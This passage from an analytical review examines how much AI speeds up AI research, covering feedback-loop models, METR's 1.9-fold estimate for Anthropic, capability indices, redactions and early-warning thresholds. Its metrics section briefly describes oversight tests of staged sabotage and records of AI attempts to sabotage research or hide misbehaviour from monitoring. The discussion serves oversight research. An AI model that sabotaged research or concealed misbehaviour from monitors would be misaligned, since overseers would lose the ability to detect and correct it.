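In the first term, *g<sub>A</sub>* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and *g<sub>R</sub>* is the growth rate of research effort, which combines people, AI and compute for experiments. Their ratio is the return to research. The second term is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%. The third is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

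The two conditions are mathematically the same if *x* is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and the delay is zero. The strength of the economists' core feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce better models that find better algorithms, then equals χ*a*. The resistance from ideas becoming harder to find equals σ. Burtsev adds the delay and the transfer between laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues add loops through data and money, in which better models earn revenue that pays for more chips. They apply the same mathematical test to several loops that Burtsev applies to several laboratories, so loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can sustain one together.

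The economists' version includes numerical estimates. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the return to research is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate the third term at about 6.5 on this index. The condition then holds if each extra index point raises research effort by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

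The best estimate was that uplift grows by about 9% for each point a model's score rises. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown any uplift. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold rise over 16 points works out to that rate, compounded. Multiplying the three terms gives a loop strength of about 0.56, well below 1.

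That figure is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimated the uplift, and they note that labour is only part of research effort. If labour counts for half, a fourfold labour uplift doubles research effort, and the loop strength falls to about 0.28. But a recent rise might not show in a 16-point average, and the economists believe that the return on each point is increasing.

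### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and argues that this acceleration could compound very quickly. As models improve, they should speed up researchers more and more, and those researchers should produce better models sooner. Cotra concludes that if this continues, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

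A doubled pace is compatible with very different futures. Suppose a laboratory now makes two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in each calendar year. The time it needs for the next ten years' worth depends on how the pace changes as it goes along:

| Change in pace after each year's worth of progress | Time needed for ten years' worth |
|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | 8.4 years |
| Stays the same | 5 years |
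| Rises by 20% | 2.5 years |
| Doubles | 1 year |

Only the last two rows involve compounding. All four start from the doubling that METR found, so we can't use it to tell which row describes Anthropic.

Cotra estimates a tenfold labour uplift. With all of it counted as research effort, the economists' condition holds only if the uplift built up over fewer than 15 index points. If labour is half of research, the limit is about seven points. Anthropic's models had already gained 16 points by Opus 4.8 and have improved since, so even with Cotra's much larger uplift, the loop has on average been too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

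The most recent index points could be worth far more than the average point. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's results that each point must recently have multiplied research productivity by a larger factor than before. If most of the uplift came from the last few points, the loop could already be above 1. The compounding Cotra argues for is therefore possible under the economists' model, but it depends on how recent the gains are.

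Burtsev's model adds the delay. For a small extra gain to grow tenfold within a year, *R* would have to be at least 3.2 with a delay of six months, or 1.2 with a delay of one month. An explosion within a year is much more plausible if most of the important improvements feed back quickly, as better harnesses and post-training do, than if each has to wait for a new pretraining run. *R* would also have to stay high as the easy ideas ran out.

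In November 2026, Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought examined each stage of the loop in *Updates from METR report*. He found the largest change in the link from more capable models to more research labour. Index scores had risen by about two years' worth of progress, but Davidson would have expected so much extra labour to require a much larger rise. The link from total research effort back to better models also looked somewhat stronger than before, because factors other than AI seem to have caused part of the speed-up in late 2025.

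Compute bottlenecks would appear in the remaining link, from labour to total research effort. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, which the doubling doesn't test. METR reported no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

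Very fast progress may not need compounding. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company forced to choose would keep its AI researchers over its human ones. They extended recent trends in research taste, in Anthropic's automation index and in the uplift that staff report, and got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They did not assume that automation would speed up progress any further. Their record is a reason for caution, though their error here was to expect too little acceleration. Three months earlier, the chance of this much AI-driven acceleration by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

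People who closely follow the same evidence still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts the chance above 50%. Both think even a 20% chance would justify serious planning.

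### The unmeasured parameters

The main objection to all these calculations is that their most important inputs are guesses. Burtsev says that no direct estimates constrain *a*, β or *k*. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence about how much a more capable model raises research effort, and they found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research. In a METR note about their paper, two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

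The economists' own sources show how easily the answer could change. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite estimates ranging from 2.5-fold to tenfold. With their other figures unchanged, the threshold moves like this:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
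| 10-fold | 7% |

At the tenfold rate, the economists' estimate of 9% per point would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Other uncertainties raise the threshold. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort produces less progress than the economists assumed, and the loop is weaker. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

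Using a single number for capability is also a problem, because AI may be able to improve only some parts of the training process. The loop might then look self-sustaining for a while before stalling on the parts AI can't improve, as Amdahl's law would predict. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts.

An experiment the economists describe fits this pattern. Researchers at METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that a community of programmers competes to train as quickly as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first but had almost stopped making progress by the time the run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% improvement, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on a heavily optimized program, so it may not apply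 to newer agents or to a whole laboratory.

One reply to the objection is that some of Burtsev's conclusions hold for any values of *a* and σ. The baseline pace cancels out, the delay limits the rate of amplification, and laboratories with two-way transfer can amplify more together than apart. This is a fair defence of the model as a guide to what matters, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular laboratory is above or below 1 today.

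Whitfill and Cunningham, by contrast, can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Bottlenecks in data, compute or experiments might end it early, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. Missing measurements are therefore no reason to assume that the loop is either weak or strong. A company that cited the 9% estimate as proof of safety would make the same mistake as a critic who cited the doubling as proof of an explosion.

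Laboratories could fill some of these gaps. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial of how much extra capability raises productivity. A company might run it by giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one. They also suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute to find out how well one replaces the other. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would have the usual weaknesses of self-reports, but outsiders currently don't have access to even this kind of evidence.

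## Measuring how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory

To measure overall acceleration, researchers compare a laboratory with its own past, so they don't have to add up what each person, model and chip contributed. But the comparison needs a scale that covers several years of models. A single benchmark rarely provides one, because models soon go from failing most of its questions to answering nearly all of them.

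### How a capability index combines benchmarks

A capability index gets around this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how this works for an index of mathematical skill. The method assumes that the chance of model *i* answering question *j* correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

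Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer finds the values that best match the models' actual answers. In this invented example, *a* is 1 for every question, the easy test has a difficulty of 0 and the hard test has a difficulty of 3:

| Model | Ability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
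|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| B | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| C | 5 | 99% | 88% |

Each model is two units more capable than the one before, but anyone who saw only the easy test results would think that progress had almost stopped after model B.

Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match the scale of its broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers models that the public has never used.

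### From a bent line to an acceleration factor

The next step is to plot each model's score against its date and fit a line with one bend:

$$y = c + m_1 t + (m_2 - m_1)\max(0,\; t - t_0)$$

The line rises at *m*<sub>1</sub> points a year until the date *t*<sub>0</sub> and at *m*<sub>2</sub> points a year afterwards. The acceleration factor is *m*<sub>2</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI accepts a bend only if it improves the fit by more than a penalty for the extra complexity.

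Suppose a laboratory's best model scores 120 in January 2024, 135 in January 2025, 150 in January 2026 and 180 in January 2027. The slope has doubled from 15 points a year to 30, so the speedup factor is 2, meaning the laboratory made two years of progress at its former rate in the last year.

A single jump can produce a similar result. Suppose the laboratory kept improving at 15 points a year after January 2026 but also gained nine extra points in July, when it first trained a much larger model. A line that starts from the old trend and is fitted to the next four quarterly scores would rise by about 26 points a year, for a factor of 1.7. After another year on the same path, the factor would fall to 1.4. Scores from later models therefore help to distinguish a jump from a lasting change of pace.

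The factor also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, just as a degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. If each point above 150 represented half as much improvement as each point below it, the laboratory in the example would not have accelerated.

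### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, used a capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, METR wrote that they also saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the company's analyses of its speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

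METR worked from the unreleased models' scores and the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, but did not ask to try the models itself. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers those dates among the most useful information in the assessment because they put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. METR relies on donations and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

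METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Acceleration factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| Other ways to analyse the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 | Mainly different assumptions about how hard the tasks are |
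| Models from all developers | 1.4 | The wider field |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | All the evidence, including what the public can't see |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because it doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of models or the shape of the scale. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, the factor ranged from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had hardly accelerated, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. These results illustrate Lewis's objection.

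METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the later rise reflected ability the models already had. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make progress across the field a poor guide to Anthropic's.

Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed with the overall judgement. It is not a statistical result, although Mowshowitz calls its range a confidence interval. It concerns "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

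Results from unreleased models make it less likely that the acceleration was a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's published model reports was about 1.7, and that adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. After a single jump, later models should have lowered the estimate, as in the invented example. dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger model family than Opus, followed by improvement at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This is an informal reading of a graph with few points, but it suggests that the lasting acceleration could be smaller than 1.9.

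### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and stressed that this was very uncertain. The percentage refers to the extra progress, not to all of it. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, AI accounts for 0.8 of the additional unit, and the company would make 1.2 without it. AI would then be multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The result depends on both estimates:

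| Overall acceleration | Share due to AI | Pace without AI | Factor by which AI multiplies the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.1 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, better data and new training methods could still explain it. In the interviews, one researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so some experiments never happened, but that people now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The twelvefold uplift that staff reported came from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR gave it little weight. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

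Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI now causes most of the acceleration, so outsiders can't follow the argument from this evidence to the 80% figure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence of what caused the acceleration.

Attributing progress to AI is harder than measuring speed because it requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and no such company exists for comparison. The contributions of employees and AI also overlap. If a new employee uses agents to run five experiments in a day instead of one, the laboratory gets no experiments without the employee and only one without the agents, so any division of the credit between them is partly arbitrary.

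OpenAI's history offers a rough comparison. After METR's report appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. That year the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak for anyone to credit them with the change. The rate at which Anthropic's models improved did not rise in 2024, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

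An analysis Epoch AI published in April gives this explanation some support. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each predicted later models. On three of the measures, the best fit was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch warns that several changes happened within the same few months, so it can't say which was responsible.

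METR agrees that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it thinks AI had become the main cause a year later. This is possible, because the easy gains from a new training method run out while agents keep improving. But nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's progress since the break as roughly a straight line. Both accounts can be right only if the help from AI grew about as fast as the other benefits faded. The public evidence doesn't show whether this happened, and the 80% should be treated as the opinion of well-informed people rather than a measurement.

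Even with a large share for AI, the acceleration in the assessment came mostly from people working with AI rather than from models doing research alone. METR found that AI could not yet produce major advances in the core parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, and METR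 had not reached a conclusion by then.

Anthropic's published estimate shows how much redaction can matter. In a public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. METR also read the private version, which, according to Brinsa, had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used the private numbers to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The wording mattered because Anthropic had tied a warning threshold to a doubling, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models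 had already crossed that threshold.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That may well be true, but Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decided what to redact.

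Publishing everything might not have settled the matter either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. But full publication would have let other analysts test the 80% against different assumptions, as they did with the published index. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to soften its criticism.

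### What the scores leave out

METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated, meaning the best models answer nearly every question correctly. Under the formula for ability, a drop in score from 50% to 49.5% lowers a model's estimated ability by 0.02 units, while a drop from 99.3% to 98.8% lowers it by about 0.5. A handful of badly worded questions could therefore move the newest models far up or down the index, and those models determine the slope after October 2025.

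METR says the true acceleration could be higher than its estimate if automation is closer than it appears, and lower if factors other than AI matter more than METR thinks or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing a gain of about 29 points a year since the break, which at METR's estimated factor of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's normal rate was 18, the factor would fall to 1.6, even though the company's current pace is unchanged.

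The benchmarks also measure the kind of work at which AI companies find it easiest to improve their models. In Epoch's study, progress sped up on three measures that consisted largely of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. The fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed one.

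Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had previously found that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people, doubled about every four months. The new tests included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work needed judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

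Designing a useful test is a normal part of AI research, so this failure involves work closer to a laboratory's than most benchmark questions do. It is consistent with the finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it shows the risk of assuming that the company's research judgement, or everything else its models do, is improving at the same rate.

### Whether discoveries have sped up

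Faster research should eventually lead to more discoveries. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to check whether the pace of discovery had changed around January 2026. They included discoveries regardless of whether anyone credited AI with them.

| Field | Evidence in the public record | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in software | 9 in the data-transfer program cURL in all of 2025, and 36 by late June 2026; 6 in the encryption software OpenSSL in 2025, and 39 by early August 2026 | Sharp acceleration |
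| Mathematics | Three problems from well-known lists solved with AI in 2026; monthly papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July | Some acceleration, but hard to measure |
| Optimization | Seven long-running records, including chess software, data compression and the training of small models | No clear acceleration |

The count of security flaws overstates the practical change. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly catalogued flaws grew by 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used grew by 10%. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its discovery, so the number of flaws used may still rise to match. In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush considered the three solved problems only weak evidence, and the number of papers doesn't show how many contain real discoveries.

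Optimization is the closest of the three to AI research, and Cunningham and Rush were puzzled to find so little change there. In the public competition to train NanoGPT faster, they counted five contributions credited to AI, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. The competition sped up after September 2025, at about the same time as Anthropic's models, and some participants may have used AI without mentioning it. But progress had been slow for the previous eight months, so the speedup could also be a return to normal.

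Amdahl's law may explain part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important calculation in the Gemini models 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. Cunningham and Rush suggest other explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than to optimize programs, or models may be better at finding flaws.

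Laboratories may also be keeping their discoveries secret. This would reconcile the two METR studies, since Anthropic could be finding more efficient methods at an increasing rate without publishing them. Anthropic also limits what outsiders can discover with its models. Its report on Claude Fable 5 describes measures that make the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models.

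## Indicators and thresholds that should give early warning

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast came a year after the change began. A warning has to come sooner, while a laboratory can still add safeguards or slow down. Companies therefore set early warning thresholds, which are measured levels that trigger precautions before the dangerous condition arrives. Before setting one, a company has to decide whether to measure its models' abilities or the behaviour of the whole research system.

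### Testing the model and tracking the organization

A model-level test measures how much research one model can do alone. A laboratory can run such a test before the model has any effect on its researchers' work. On OpenAI's self-improvement index, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%. The rise of 16.2 points suggests that the newer model can do more research unaided, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's next model will arrive any sooner.

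An organization-level indicator tracks how the research system is changing, for example how much work its staff hand to agents or how fast its models improve. Anthropic's automation index and METR's acceleration factor are both indicators of this kind.

Each kind of indicator can miss changes that the other would detect. Suppose a laboratory uses the same model from January to June but builds a much better system for testing its agents' ideas, and the fraction of AI's possible contribution that reaches the next model rises from 0.5 to 0.8. In the earlier example of Burtsev's formula, that change alone lifted the reproduction number from 0.75 to 1.2, enough for small gains to start amplifying. The model's test score would be the same in June as in January, but a count of the improvements accepted each month would show the change.

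Suppose the laboratory finishes a model that can plan and run a research project by itself, and only a small safety team uses it for the first month. The laboratory's code output, hiring and pace of progress look normal. A model-level test could reveal the new ability on the first day, but the organization-level indicators would change only after researchers had begun to depend on the model. By then, the model might already have contributed to its successor.

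Even a model-level assessment can depend heavily on what the company provides. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to research an open-ended question and write a report. Another was a low-budget version of the competition to train NanoGPT quickly.

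### Fourteen ways to track research automation

Chan and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for organization-level indicators. They describe 14 metrics in four groups: experiments, staff surveys, records of daily work, and facts about the organization's structure and spending. The table covers the main ones.

| Metric | What it counts | Timing | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests (experiment) | Scores on tasks such as replicating a paper or choosing an idea to test | Leads | Tasks leak into training data, or a company leaves out weak results |
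| Oversight tests (experiment) | The share of staged sabotage that a laboratory's checks catch | Leads | The company stages only sabotage that is easy to spot |
| Compute efficiency (experiment) | The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score | Lags | Better data or larger training runs produce the same fall without any automation |
| High-stakes decisions (survey) | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Lags | Staff understate AI's role to protect their reputations |
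| Defects (work records) | The share of AI-produced code and analyses that contain errors | Lags | Reviewers who look less carefully find fewer errors |
| Subversion incidents (work records) | AI's attempts to sabotage real research or hide misbehaviour | Lags | Successful concealment looks the same as good behaviour |
| Capital share (organization) | Compute's share of all research spending | Lags | Chip prices change |
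| Permission lists (organization) | What agents may do without human approval | Leads | People approve requests without reading them |

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened, and they single out tests of research ability as a possible leading indicator. Lists of what agents are permitted to do can also give some warning, because a company has to let an agent launch training runs before the agent can launch one.

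In an oversight test, a company copies part of its research environment and instructs a model to do something harmful there, such as spoiling an experiment or inserting a hidden weakness into code. If the company's reviewers and monitoring software catch 45 of 50 attempts, the detection rate is 90%. This rate measures how well the checks catch sabotage, but not whether a model would try it without instructions. Companies need the incident records to judge that, and those records leave out any sabotage the monitoring didn't detect.

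The defect metric comes closest to measuring the oversight gap, which is the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. A company would take a random sample of code changes, data analyses and logs from training runs. For each item, it would record the kind of human review, how serious any errors were, and whether anyone found them before the work was used. If errors become more common while the amount of review stays the same, the models need closer supervision. The figures are easy to manipulate, since one company might count a quick glance as a review and another might count only a detailed audit.

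The survey of high-stakes decisions would track AI's role in them, which a count of completed tasks can miss. Each time staff approved a major training run, they would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing productivity gains between teams. If a pretraining team reported working three times as fast with AI and a safety team only 1.5 times as fast, the company would have an early sign that its models might improve faster than its ability to make them safe.

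Capital share is much easier to calculate but harder to interpret. If a company spends $6 billion of an $8 billion research budget on compute, its capital share is 75%. As agents replace human work, the share should rise. But if chips became a third more expensive, the same compute would cost $8 billion out of a $10 billion budget, and the share would reach 80% with no change in how anyone worked.

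The metrics are more useful together. A larger role for AI in high-stakes decisions might be harmless if the models were reliable, and more defects might be tolerable if people caught them all. A company that saw both increase at once would have good reason to worry.

A harder problem is that a small increase in automation can greatly increase research speed. Suppose agents did 95% of a laboratory's research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. By Amdahl's law, the laboratory would work 20 times faster. At 99%, it would work 100 times faster. The automated share would rise by only four percentage points while the speed rose fivefold. Chan and colleagues warn about this case, in which a laboratory automates nearly everything, speeds up only moderately, and then removes the last bottleneck. Headcount could also be falsely reassuring, because human work may become more valuable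 until just before AI can replace it.

### How much computing power goes to safety

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how companies divide their compute among activities such as pretraining, experiments and internal agents. Anthropic has published part of this information. In its September 2026 figures, about 6% of its research compute went to safety.

The percentage of research compute that goes to safety doesn't by itself show whether safety research is keeping up. If a company tripled its research compute and the safety share fell from 6% to 4%, its safety researchers would still have twice as much compute as before. Some safety work needs little compute, and some of the most important work might be limited by the number of people who can do it. The share also depends heavily on what the company counts as safety compute. If it included the models that monitor its agents, the share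 could rise just because it was running more agents.

METR planned to examine how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe, which could have settled some of these questions, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment halfway through. Outsiders therefore have only a number that Anthropic calculated using its own categories. The 6% figure is still worth publishing if its definition stays the same, because a large change from one report to the next would then need an explanation.

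Chan and colleagues expect most of their metrics to be hard to verify, because companies collect the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. They suggest hiring outside organizations to gather some of the data by a standard method. Companies could also report the most sensitive figures confidentially, or governments could publish totals for the whole industry.

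### What the experts at CSET's workshop would watch

CSET groups its indicators by the kind of evidence they provide. The first group consists of broad abilities that a model would probably need before it could automate most research: completing tasks that take people months, learning new facts and skills while working, and handling "messy" tasks. A messy task might have unclear instructions, depend on other people and have no simple measure of success. Most benchmarks leave out such tasks because they are hard to grade.

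The second group is a ladder of research skills:

1. Software and hardware engineering, such as fixing code or managing a computing cluster.
2. Conducting experiments and analysing the results.
3. Proposing experiments and recognizing what their results mean.
4. Setting a research direction and coordinating a whole programme.

How long models take to move from one rung to the next gives a rough idea of when they might reach the top. But CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs in January 2026, and it expects little evidence about them until shortly before full automation. METR's November tests, in which models failed to design useful new tests of AI, began to fill this gap. A marked improvement at that task would be a more informative warning than a further gain of a few points on a programming benchmark.

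The third group of indicators comes from inside companies. These reflect real use but usually lag behind it. One is the amount of compute that goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, which would show how far managers trust their agents' judgement. Another is the gap between the models a company uses internally and the ones it sells. A company that gains a lot from automated research has a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer. Outsiders who see the gap widen would still need to ask why, because the company might also be holding a model back because it is dangerous.

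CSET also suggests watching whether people keep finding new work to do. On what it calls the "expanding pie" view, each round of automation creates a need for human contributions that AI can't yet make, so progress might be very fast while people remain central to it. The "meta-work" of managing agents at Anthropic fits this view. If old tasks disappeared and no new ones replaced them, full automation would be closer.

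None of these indicators is likely to end the argument about whether an intelligence explosion is coming. CSET found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress could both explain away contrary evidence. For example, when models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, some people saw a sign of limited intelligence, and others saw poor software that would soon improve. This makes it more important for companies to decide in advance which results would make them act, because otherwise they could treat each result as another reason to wait.

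### The companies' thresholds

Chan and colleagues quote the companies' thresholds as they stood in March 2026, and Cotra describes the one that Anthropic adopted in July.

| Company | What crosses the threshold | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate within one year | The pace of progress |
| Anthropic, from July 2026 | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | The pace of progress and its cause |
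| OpenAI, "High" level, March 2026 | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The effect of a model on staff |
| Google DeepMind, March 2026 | A model could significantly accelerate AI development | The potential of a model |

Anthropic's new threshold requires two things. First, the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was doing much of the research. Second, automation must be a plausible cause of the speedup, so that faster growth in compute or some other input doesn't meet the threshold on its own.

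The change of baseline could make the threshold harder to reach. Suppose progress averaged 10 points a year between 2018 and 2024, but 15 during its fastest sustained period. A doubling would mean 20 points a year under the old rule and 30 under the new one. The new rule also leaves the company to decide what counts as sustained and when AI began to contribute much, whereas the old rule named fixed years.

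OpenAI's threshold probably corresponds to a much smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. If the imaginary assistant doubled each researcher's effective work, Cotra's assumptions would imply that algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and models only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. They also imply that doubling the pace of progress would require multiplying each researcher's effective work by at least 4. OpenAI could therefore cross its threshold well before Anthropic crossed its own, even if the two companies were equally automated. OpenAI's threshold is also difficult to measure, because nobody can observe how the same researchers would have done with a human assistant instead.

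Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security once a model could significantly accelerate AI development, which makes sense because a thief could use such a model to speed up another laboratory. Chan and colleagues' summary of the framework gives no number for "significantly", so it can't support a comparison with Anthropic's position.

A threshold based on the observed pace of progress has a built-in delay, because a company needs scores from several models to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. If it waits six months for those scores while progress runs at twice the old rate, it will make what used to be a year's progress in that time. Anthropic's rule is meant to avoid this delay by letting an expected doubling count. But forecasts have been poor. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies this question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15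 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How Anthropic's threshold worked in practice

Anthropic's threshold has had the most thorough public test, and the problems began before the company changed it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any weaker model it had made, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based much of this argument on a survey of its staff.

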